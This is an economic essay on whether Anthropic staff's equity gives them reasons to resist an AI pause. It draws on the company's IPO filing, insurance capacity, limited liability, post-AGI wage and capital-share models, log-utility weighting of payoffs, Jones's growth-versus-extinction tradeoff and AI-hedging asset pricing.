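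According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and so face "potentially significant uninsured losses".

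Those are losses to Anthropic, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors how they might lose money. Victims, not investors, would bear any harm beyond the company's value. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. He has a point, but a company has little reason to distinguish extinction from bankruptcy in a document for shareholders, who would lose their investment either way.

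*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) supports the warning about capacity, estimating that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover. All US property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, the money left after setting aside what they expect to pay in claims. Damages equal to Anthropic's value at its offer price, also about $1.1 trillion, would use up that surplus if they fell entirely on insurers.

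Developers have bought far less cover than that. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing a 2025 Financial Times report, puts OpenAI's insurance against emerging AI risks at about $300 million. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits instead, so its shareholders would be insuring themselves. Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. A company worth $1.1 trillion could easily survive a bill of that size, which would reduce a $10 million stake by about $14,000.

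Insurers have also been narrowing ordinary policies. By the middle of 2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Trout thinks older exclusions in existing policies almost certainly rule out cover for war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the likelier forms of a very large AI disaster.

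Anthropic's warning is about what insurers can sell, but shareholders also have little reason to buy insurance. Shavell showed that if a person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70 per cent of the premium pays for losses he would never have borne. In the two-project example, 84 per cent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that shareholders could otherwise leave to victims. A company run purely for its shareholders would decline the policy even at a fair price.

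Governments could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful otherwise. AI looks like a difficult case. Bloomberg Law reports that some new AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, and that Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control what their models do.

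### Reasons for caution beyond the share price

Limited liability protects an employee's savings from her company's creditors, but it doesn't protect her life. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, avoiding that risk of dying along with everybody she loves could easily be worth more to her than $10 million. This gives her a strong selfish reason to want extinction prevented, but it doesn't support the catastrophe argument, which is about shares, because a colleague who owns none has just as much reason to fear for her life.

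Fear of death is also a weaker motive when a disaster kills only some people. If an AI-designed pathogen killed 1 per cent of humanity, around 80 million people, the employee's own risk of dying would be about 1 in 100. Even at $1 million per life, far less than governments in rich countries typically use, the deaths would amount to a loss of $80 trillion, more than seventy times Anthropic's value at the offer price. Neither her shares nor her own risk of death would reflect more than a small fraction of that loss.

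Diversified investors have a different reason for caution. A pension fund that holds shares in the AI company may also own shares in the hospitals, banks and airlines that a disaster would damage. Suppose, in the two-project example, that a fund owns the same fraction of every company. The hasty project adds an average of $170 billion to the AI company's value and causes an average of $420 billion of uncompensated harm, so the fund loses overall if more than about 40 per cent of that harm falls on its other companies. This is plausible for a cyberattack that stops business across a country, but less plausible for a pandemic, because most of the harm would be deaths, which share prices don't reflect.

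Diversified owners therefore have an interest in preventing some disasters, but at Anthropic they have little power to act on it because the founders hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries no votes except where the law requires them. The trustees who can choose most of the directors might restrain the company, but for reasons other than protecting investors' portfolios.

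The example employee isn't diversified at all, so she is more cautious about bankruptcy than a fund would be. The hasty project gives her a nine-in-ten chance of an extra $3 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million of her $12 million. She could sensibly refuse that gamble even though she would gain on average. But she would be just as wary of a product launch that had a one-in-ten chance of bankrupting the company without hurting anyone.

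Reputation and regulation make accidents more expensive for a company than the damages alone. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". A developer therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' safety as well as its own. But it bears only part of the loss if its own model damages the whole industry's reputation, which weakens its reason to take care. Lost customers and new restrictions reduce V in the formula, so they matter most in accidents that the company survives. They can't make extinction cost shareholders more than bankruptcy would. Rules that apply before an accident, such as mandatory tests, avoid this limit because the company must obey them while it still has something to lose.

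Another restraint is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects. They could cite this duty to reject the hasty project. But the duty doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and directors who expect a rival to take the same gamble may persuade themselves that refusing would help nobody.

Trout began the 2025 study expecting companies' inability to pay to be the biggest distortion in the AI industry, but came to think that other forces, such as the race for market share, mattered at least as much. Trout tested whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt a developer. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would clearly survive it, while many start-ups might not. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was an uncertain case, but it now holds more than six times the $20 billion in cash.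 Trout does not think OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, partly because people running these companies also care about future profits and about things other than money.

That is an intuition, but a reasonable one. It suggests that financial incentives explain less of what AI leaders do than the theory of limited liability implies. It doesn't show that the incentives are sound for larger disasters, because insurers stop providing coverage at roughly $20 billion, and the disasters that most worry people in the industry would cost hundreds or thousands of times more.

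Limited liability caps what people can lose as owners, but it doesn't excuse what they do themselves. Shavell discusses "piercing the corporate veil", in which courts make shareholders pay for a company's wrongs, and argues that this reduces risk to the degree that the people who pay have money and control over the company. An employee who owns one in every 110,000 shares has almost no control. The founders have both, but their seven Anthropic stakes together, worth about $140 billion at the offer price, would cover less than 3 per cent of a $5 trillion disaster. Criminal law can threaten people with prison whatever their wealth, though Shavell notes that such punishments are costly for society to impose. Prosecutors would also have to show who was at fault, and an engineer who ran a training job as instructed would probably face little risk of punishment.

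## What money could buy after advanced AI

In the outcomes where the example employee's shares are worth something, they pay her about $27.2 million on average. The capital argument holds that this money would do more for her than the same sum does today, because AI would have taken over the work people now do for a living. People who make this argument often treat three claims as one: that capital will earn more after AGI, that it is therefore wise to save now, and that shares in a particular AI company are the right capital to own. The employee needs all three to conclude that a pause threatens her with an outsized loss. Economists have a good case that capital will earn more, but it is much less clear that her employer's shares will.

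### Money that no longer has to persuade anyone

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) responds to people who say that money won't matter once AGI exists. "Capital" in the essay includes factories, data centres and software as well as the money to buy them. Rudolf starts from the assumption that AI does nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people.

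1. Capital becomes a general substitute for labour, because anyone who can pay for computing can get the work done.
2. Money buys results more reliably than it does now, since its owner no longer needs talented people to cooperate.
3. People who have only their labour to offer lose their bargaining power over employers and governments.
4. Nobody can work their way up from nothing, and governments have little reason to redistribute, so those who own capital at the time of the change keep their lead.

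Talent is hard to buy today. Rich people who lack expertise can't easily tell who is good, the best people are rare, and many of them care more about a mission than about pay. L Rudolf L gives the example of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which started two years before SpaceX and still fell far behind it, though one reader replied that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin, which would undercut the example. Pay at AI companies is a better example. Anthropic offers equity as a large part of pay because it competes for scarce people. A company that could copy an AI researcher as easily as a file would have no reason to share ownership with new recruits.

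Like Kulveit and colleagues, L Rudolf L doubts that governments would stay generous to people whose work and military service they no longer needed. The essay cites the historian Walter Scheidel's book *The Great Leveler*, which traces every large fall in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. Without such a shock, the ranking of families would stay more or less fixed, so a person's standing might depend on, for example, whether an uncle had worked on OpenAI's technical staff.

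Many readers took this as advice about their savings, so L Rudolf L added a note to correct them. According to the note, the main point is that AI makes people less important relative to machines and other capital, which weakens society's reasons to care about people and entrenches those who already have power. In a later review of the essay, L Rudolf L regretted not discouraging readers more firmly from joining AI companies or trading firms to build up capital. When asked what a bystander should accumulate, L Rudolf L put social connections ahead of money.

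Anthropic shares do little to restore this lost influence because the founders control most of the votes. An employee with $10 million of ordinary shares could be rich in the future L Rudolf L describes and still have almost no say in it.

### Wages and the capital share when machines can do every task

A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from its capital and labour. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build theirs from a large set of small tasks. People can do every task, and machines can do a fraction F that grows over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. For example, a restaurant with no one to wash the plates can't keep serving just by hiring more cooks.

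If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, a simple version of their formula is

output = 1 ÷ (F² ÷ K + (1 − F)² ÷ L)

This version sets the general level of technology to 1 and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one task can replace another, to 0.5. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output, and the return on capital is what one more unit of capital adds. The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital. The table assumes ten units of capital and one of labour.

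| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 9% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 35% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 62% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 89% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 91% |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where they are in short supply. Once machines can do more than about 70 per cent of tasks, too many people crowd into too few tasks, and the wage falls. Past ten elevenths, there isn't enough human-only work for everyone, and some people have to do tasks that a machine could do just as well. From then on the formula no longer applies. Output is K + L, and a unit of labour is worth the same as a unit of capital. Workers earn what they would have earned with no machines, while each unit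 of capital earns four times what it did when machines could do 70 per cent of tasks.

Good wages in the early stages of automation therefore don't show that wages will stay high. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, where tasks are harder to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent.

After full automation, owners can keep adding capital without running out of workers to use it. If K grows from 10 to 100, the wage stays at 1 and the capital share rises from 91 to 99 per cent. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give an intuitive reason. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital in the past, its return fell and wages rose. Robots can use the extra hammers themselves, so the return on capital stops falling as capital accumulates, and the capital share heads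 towards 100 per cent.

A soaring capital share would be unprecedented. Capital has historically taken 20 to 40 per cent of income in rich countries, though its share of US business income outside farming recently reached 44 per cent. Piketty argues that accumulation by the rich has long tended to raise the capital share. Trammell rejects this, partly because a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. The case for a soaring capital share therefore depends on future machines being different from past ones, which historical trends can't confirm.

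Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Korinek and Suh find that if AI also automates research, better technology raises the returns to labour as well as to capital. If technology made everything in the table ten times as productive, the final wage would be 10, more than double the earlier peak, although labour would still get only 9 per cent of income. Trammell also allows that wages could be very high in absolute terms. But in Korinek and Suh's simulations of AGI arriving within five or twenty years, wages collapse while output grows about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case.

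### Human work that might stay scarce

These results depend on machines mastering nearly every task. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough hard ones always remain, wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise forever. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again. In that case the employee would need savings to get through the years of low wages, but her children could still earn a living.

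Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, suggests that lasting scarcity could come from a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. Live music and therapy might qualify.

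How much this would help workers depends on what rich people want to buy. If the owners of capital spent half their income on things that only humans could provide, roughly half of that income would become wages, whatever machines could do. Trammell and Patel are sceptical that such jobs would prevent full automation in the sense that matters for wages. A machine-made version only has to be good enough that customers don't move their spending to the human version as the machine-made one becomes plentiful, even if the two aren't identical.

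Another hope is that people will still have work because computing power and energy are limited. The blog post *Let them eat Nvidia chips* summarises the economics writer Noah Smith's argument that people will use AI for the most valuable work and leave the rest to humans, even where AI would do it better. This is a good argument that people will have jobs, but it doesn't settle what the jobs will pay. Wages would stay high only while computing stayed expensive, because no employer would pay much more than $2 for an hour of work that $2 of computing could replace.

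Korinek and Suh find that when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars may earn ever more while most people's work loses its value. AI company staff might expect to be in that group, but they are working to automate their own jobs. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing document as saying that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A researcher there could lose her salary before a nurse does, which would make her shares more important to her.

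### Whether it is wise to save for that world

Saving for AGI could be a mistake even if capital earns far more afterward. One critic of L Rudolf L's essay listed ways savings might not carry over: a single AI system might plan the whole economy without using money, people might lose control of AI, or a war might destroy what they owned. L Rudolf L accepted that all of these were possible but thought a planned economy less likely than the critic did, reasoning that many parties will need prices as long as they trade with one another, and that resources would be finite even if they were enormously abundant.

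Savings could also disappear without any such upheaval. *Keeping capital is the challenge* warns that people might completely lose control of their investments even if AI never turned against them, and argues that they should take this into account when they invest today.

Another reader argued for saving because people should plan mainly for futures that last a long time and in which their choices make a difference. Extinction then lowers the value of saving only in proportion to its probability. On the example employee's figures, there is a 10 per cent chance that extinction prevents her from spending her savings. That is a reason to spend somewhat more now, but hardly to stop saving.

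The operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", as quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. OpenAI also put the warning on its website, according to heise's *Investments are donations*.

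NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* overstated OpenAI's notice by describing it as a warning that AGI may make money obsolete. OpenAI wrote only that money's role was hard to know. heise thought this uncertainty, rather than the danger of failure, was the reason for the warning, but the notice also told investors that they could lose their investment. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the agreement did not oblige the company to make a profit and that it capped what both investors and employees could earn. OpenAI therefore had good reasons, unrelated to the economics of AGI, to lower its investors' expectations.

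The warning is therefore weak evidence about what money will buy. OpenAI's conduct since then is no stronger as evidence, but it points the other way. The company has replaced the capped arrangement with what it calls "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", which it would have little reason to offer if it expected money to become meaningless.

**Abundance.** Savings might also pay out when nobody needs them. L Rudolf L calculated that if American billionaires became about 70,000 times richer, 1 per cent of their wealth could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That is 16 doublings, which would take eight years if their fortunes doubled every six months. Even very modest giving by billionaires could then end poverty, and a former employee with no savings might live better than a millionaire does now.

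The critic who doubted the value of saving went further, arguing that living in a nice house instead of a cheap flat makes a real difference to someone's life, but that it's hard to think what she could do with a whole planet that she couldn't do with half of one. If so, an employee in such a world would gain little from having $50 million instead of $30 million. Readers replied that money might buy a longer life, or greater intelligence and energy, and that people who want influence can always use more money. Trammell expects the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, since there will still be only one. Extra money would soon stop making the employee more comfortable, but it could still improve her position relative to other rich people.

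**Redistribution.** People benefit from abundance only if they receive some of it. In Epoch AI's taxonomy, Trammell and Anson Ho rank proposals for sharing the gains by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces the income.

| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | The owners, subject to tax and regulation |
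| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares the state holds | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them | Citizens, as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they own and can shut down | Citizens, directly |

Trammell and Ho include kill switches because the ability to switch off a machine would give its owner bargaining power, as the ability to strike does for a worker. Kill switches sound absurd, and Trammell and Ho concede that careless use of them would be very dangerous. A basic income would not give people this bargaining power, because it depends on the state continuing to pay people whose labour it no longer needs, and on companies continuing to obey the state.

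Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already supports large groups whose labour employers value little, including disabled and elderly people, and this does not have to stop. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because today's pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and those workers pay the taxes and staff the police.

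Governments would also have to raise the money. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become politically easier as long as democracy lasts, because a country would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters see inherited capital income as less deserved than wages. But capital can move to avoid taxes. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, she needs about a decade to have twice as much there. If it earns 100 per cent, she needs a year. Countries would therefore have to agree on a common tax at the time when refusing would be most profitable for any one of them.

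The employee can't assume that such a tax will or won't be introduced. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists AI-specific taxes among the risks that the company described to investors. Her savings would matter most if the state were strong enough to protect her property but couldn't or wouldn't share the gains with everyone else. She would need her shares much less if the state distributed the gains generously, and she might lose them if it stopped enforcing property rights.

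### Whether an AI company's shares are the right capital

Even in that future, an investor's returns would depend on the kind of capital they owned. Trammell and Patel point out that housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and that an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. They expect companies to do much better than housing, especially start-ups built around AI from the start. The employee's shares look good by this standard, and she got them when most outsiders couldn't buy any.

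But they warn that share prices could fall even though dividends in general should rise. A share that pays $1 a year for ever is worth $20 when investors can earn 5 per cent elsewhere. If AI triples the dividend but raises interest rates to 30 per cent, the share is worth $10. Its owner could still be better off, since the share now pays $3 a year. But someone who had planned to sell it to buy a house would have half as much to spend, and would be worse off unless houses had become cheaper too. Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends, so its shareholders depend on the share price.

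It is harder to say whether AI companies would outperform other companies. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have usually captured less of the profit than the owners of whatever complements it. Railways enriched the people who could now ship goods cheaply far more than railway owners and engineers. Developers do tend to capture more of the profit than the average company, which is a reason to own some of their shares, but not necessarily to own only those.

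Some of the complements are already expensive. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026. Three months at that rate would cost $9.3 billion, more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If spending by Anthropic's customers grows enormously, these suppliers may be able to raise their prices when the contracts end.

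Suppliers may eventually lose their advantage too. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns, possibly for a long time, until companies have built enough of it. After that it would earn the same as any other capital. An investor who wanted to always own whatever was scarce would have to keep moving her money.

One reader of L Rudolf L's essay thought its whole argument failed because, once AI replaces labour, value moves to the next bottleneck, such as chip factories, electricity or rare minerals, and "capital" stops being a useful category. An ice cream truck and a rare earth refinery are both capital, but only the refinery would make its owner powerful. L Rudolf L replied that chip factories and power stations are capital too. Both are right. The claim that owners will gain at the expense of workers survives the objection, but the claim that any particular owner will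 gain is weaker.

The companies' documents suggest that they expect to compete with one another. OpenAI said that its capped-profit structure had made sense when one developer of AGI looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in "a world of many great AGI companies". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its listing document that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself. An Anthropic employee who keeps her shares therefore needs the company to beat its rivals, or at least keep up with them.

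Her illustrative forecast assumes that the shares rise fivefold if wages collapse and gains are concentrated. Suppose five developers have equal value today and, in that outcome, one of them wins everything. Its shares rise 25-fold and the others become worthless. An employee who keeps $10 million in one company has a one-in-five chance of $250 million and a four-in-five chance of losing it all. If she instead owned $2 million of each, she would be certain to have $50 million. The average is the same, but the undiversified employee has a four-in-five chance of having only her other $2 million in a world without wages. If she fears being left without capital, she has good reason to own some of every developer and no special reason to protect her employer's lead.

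## Weighing each payoff by what money is worth in that outcome

The employee can put the catastrophe argument and the capital argument on one scale. For each outcome she multiplies three numbers, then adds up the results:

value of a dollar of shares = sum over all outcomes of (probability × payoff × marginal value of money)

The payoff is what a dollar of shares today would pay in that outcome, so it is $3 if the shares triple. The marginal value of money is how much better off one more dollar would make her in that outcome. It is higher the poorer she is. The catastrophe argument concerns the outcome's probability and the payoff, and the capital argument concerns the marginal value of money.

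Economists price assets in almost the same way. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write the price of any asset as the average of its future payoffs, each weighted by how much investors would value a dollar at that time and in that outcome. A market price uses the weights of the people who trade, but the employee should use her own, which may be very different.

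Extinction adds nothing to the sum, because the shares would pay zero and nobody would be alive to value a dollar. It affects the shares' value only by making the other outcomes less likely. If the employee raised her estimate of extinction from 10 to 20 per cent and lowered the other probabilities in proportion, her shares and her savings account would each be worth one-ninth less to her.

A disaster that ruins only her company also adds nothing. She would badly want an extra dollar after losing most of her wealth, but the shares wouldn't provide one.

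### The first dollar of shares and the ten-millionth

To calculate the marginal value, she needs a utility function, which is a formula for how well off a given amount of money makes her. A common choice is the logarithm, which implies that every doubling of wealth brings the same improvement, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. One more dollar is then worth 1 ÷ wealth. With wealth in millions, an extra dollar is worth 1 to someone with $1 million and about 0.02 to someone with $52 million.

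The table applies this to the forecast used earlier. It compares the employee with a colleague who has the same $2 million of other wealth but no shares. It excludes wages and assumes that the $2 million keeps its value as long as people survive.

| Outcome | Probability × payoff | Employee's wealth | Score for the employee | Score for the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 35% × 3 = 1.05 | $32 million | 1.05 ÷ 32 = 0.033 | 1.05 ÷ 2 = 0.525 |
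| Concentrated gains | 20% × 5 = 1.00 | $52 million | 1.00 ÷ 52 = 0.019 | 1.00 ÷ 2 = 0.500 |
| Ordinary AI | 25% × 0.5 = 0.125 | $7 million | 0.125 ÷ 7 = 0.018 | 0.125 ÷ 2 = 0.063 |
| Company ruined | 0 | $2 million | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2.175** | | **0.070** | **1.09** |

One more dollar of shares is worth almost 16 times as much to the colleague as to the employee, because the employee already has a fortune in every outcome where the shares do well. They have the same forecast, and the shares pay them both the same.

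Concentrated gains, the outcome the capital argument relies on, accounts for 46 per cent of her expected payoff in dollars but only 28 per cent of her score. Ordinary AI accounts for 6 per cent of the dollars and 26 per cent of the score, because she would have only $7 million left and each extra dollar would matter more to her.

Within her own $10 million stake, too, the first $1 million of shares adds between eight and nine times as much to her expected utility as the last $1 million, and the first $2 million adds about half of what the whole stake adds. So the claim that capital will matter more after AGI is a strong reason to own some AI shares, but a much weaker reason for someone with $10 million of them to fear losing the last few million.

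She might even prefer to hold fewer shares. A dollar of cash that keeps its value scores 0.100 for her, more than a dollar of shares, mainly because she would still have it if her company were ruined. For the colleague, a dollar of cash scores 0.45 and a dollar of shares scores 1.09.

### When a large stake matters more

Several of these assumptions could be wrong, so the next table changes them one at a time. It gives the ratio of the colleague's score to the employee's, and the part of the employee's score that comes from concentrated gains.

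| Assumption | Colleague's score ÷ employee's | Employee's score from concentrated gains |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, no wages | 16 | 28% |
| Wages vanish only under concentrated gains | 12 | 33% |
| Extra money loses value faster | 140 | 9% |
| Necessities cost $40 million under concentrated gains | Not comparable | 62% |
| All the money goes to charity | 1 | 72% |
| Money is for influence | 1 | 41% |

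**Lost wages.** Suppose future earnings are worth $5 million to each of them, except under concentrated gains, where they are worth nothing. Losing that $5 million makes an extra dollar 3.5 times as valuable to the colleague. It makes an extra dollar about 10 per cent more valuable to the employee, who would have $52 million instead of $57 million. The capital argument rests mainly on the collapse of wages, which barely changes the value of an extra dollar to someone with a large stake.

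**How fast extra money loses value as wealth grows.** Economists often use a formula in which an extra dollar is worth 1 ÷ wealth^γ, where γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1. If γ is 2, most of the employee's score comes from ordinary AI, the outcome in which her shares halve. She would then care much more about a commercial bust than about missing a boom.

The ranking can reverse if survival becomes very expensive. Kulveit and colleagues warned that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy. Suppose that under concentrated gains it costs $40 million to support a family for life, and that only money above this line makes anyone better off. The employee would have $12 million to spare, so a dollar would be worth 1 ÷ 12 instead of 1 ÷ 52, and her total score would nearly double. If her shares paid a quarter less, she would fall just below the line. The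 colleague would be far below it even with a few extra dollars. The last few million dollars matter most in this future, but it is an extreme one in which nearly everybody else would be destitute.

**Charity.** The employee may plan to give her money away, as Anthropic's founders have pledged to do with most of theirs. A charity that buys medicine can use her ten-millionth dollar about as well as her first, so each extra dollar keeps roughly the same value as her stake grows. The table assumes that a dollar would do three times as much good under concentrated gains, when many people would have lost their livelihoods. A donor with these views should accept the capital argument in full. Its weak point is the assumption that her gifts would still be needed. If L Rudolf L is right that billionaires could end poverty with 1 per cent of their future wealth, her money would add little unless they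 refused to give.

Someone who wants influence will care about her share of total wealth, not how many dollars she has. Suppose total wealth triples in both of the high-growth futures. Her $30 million under shared growth would then buy the influence that $10 million buys now, and her $50 million under concentrated gains would buy two-thirds more. In these two futures, each dollar adds the same influence, however many she has. If only the very largest fortunes brought any influence, she might even prefer a gamble that could give her such a fortune.

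An employee who mainly wants comfort and security should therefore give the capital argument little weight once she has several million dollars. A colleague with the same stake who plans to fund charities for decades has good reason to give it a lot of weight, so the two could disagree about a pause even if they agreed on the probability of every outcome.

### Growth against extinction

Leaving extinction out of the sum is right for valuing a share, but wrong for deciding how much danger to accept, because the employee would lose her life as well as her money. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, counts both. The economist Charles Jones imagines a society that can use AI to grow faster, at the price of a small chance of extinction every year. It should continue for as long as

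δ × v ≤ g

where g is the annual growth that AI brings, δ is the annual chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption costs around $40,000.

Jones assumes growth of 10 per cent a year and an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, which he describes as "completely made up". Society should then go on until v has risen from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, v rises almost in proportion to consumption, and people should stop once they are 57 per cent richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, they should stop at once in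 both cases.

This is because when γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit that even infinite wealth can't exceed, so a richer person has less to gain from more money but just as many years of life to lose. Jones also calculates the largest one-time extinction risk worth taking for AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption. It is about 7 per cent if γ is 2 and under 3 per cent if γ is 3.

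Population cancels out of the formula, so it also applies to one person. Suppose the employee spends $400,000 a year, ten times the average. If γ is 2, her v is 69, and she should accept an annual extinction risk of at most about 0.14 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. The average American should accept up to 1.7 per cent. Growing rich from AI shares should therefore make her more careful with her life, even though the value of the shares doesn't reflect the risk of extinction.

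Better health could change this. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable one-time risk for 10 per cent growth would rise from about 5 to 29 per cent with γ at 2, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. An employee who expects AI to cure her diseases may want to hurry, but a colleague without shares could want to hurry for the same reason.

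Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion for society as a whole. In their model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small extinction risk, and might prefer not to build advanced AI if the risk could not fall to zero. The planner would accept the gamble only if utility could grow without limit, and even then would pay a great deal to make it safer.

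### AI shares as insurance for people who have none

The colleague's high score also helps explain why outsiders pay so much for AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an ordinary household that fears a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI capabilities that makes the economy richer but the household poorer. The household buys AI shares partly as insurance, because they would rise just when it needed money.

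In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. Chen sets risk aversion at 4, which makes an extra dollar 1 ÷ 0.75⁴, or about 3.2 times, as valuable to the household. AI companies' dividends also grow 3.2-fold, while other companies' dividends grow by 20 per cent. When dividend growth is multiplied by the value of a dollar, each dollar of today's AI dividends is worth about ten times as much to the household in a singularity, and each dollar of other dividends nearly four times as much.

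Investors who expect this will pay more for AI shares today. The table gives the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its annual dividend.

| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1 per cent annual chance of a singularity, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. If one singularity in five kills everyone, they cost only 1.7 times as much, because investors don't benefit from insurance against outcomes in which they die.

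Unlike Chen's household, the example employee would become wealthier in a singularity that enriched her company. She therefore doesn't need this insurance, and she already owns far more of it than any sensible household would buy. If outsiders pay extra for protection, part of the market price of her shares reflects a benefit she doesn't receive. She would then gain by selling some of them, even to a buyer with the same forecast.

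In Chen's model, the household can't buy full protection against a bad singularity because much of the most valuable AI capital belongs to founders and early investors, or to companies that don't exist yet. A very cautious household might therefore block AI development even if a good singularity were more than twice as likely as a bad one and total gains exceeded total losses. On this logic, some calls for a pause come from people who can't insure themselves, and staff with shares, who can, should be less inclined to support one.

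Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote this paper's outline and tests, but AI agents wrote most of the text and code, so the paper should be used with care. Chen admits in the preface that the proposition about blocking AI is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The pricing result is more reliable. Putting the paper's values into its formula by hand gives 13.3 for other shares, as in the table. But the size of the premium depends on the assumed risk aversion and consumption loss, and nobody has measured what either would be in a singularity.

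### What interest rates suggest about growth and doom

Share prices depend on both what investors expect companies to earn and how much they expect to value the money. An inflation-linked government bond pays a known amount after inflation, so its price depends mostly on how much people expect to value money later.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to ask whether markets expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them by then. People who expect to be dead have little reason either. In both cases borrowers have to offer savers more, so real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise. The simplest version is

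r = ρ + g ÷ σ

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. The symbol ρ stands for impatience, and it includes the annual risk of extinction. With σ at 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, and ρ at 1 per cent, growth of 1 per cent gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent, far above anything investors are used to.

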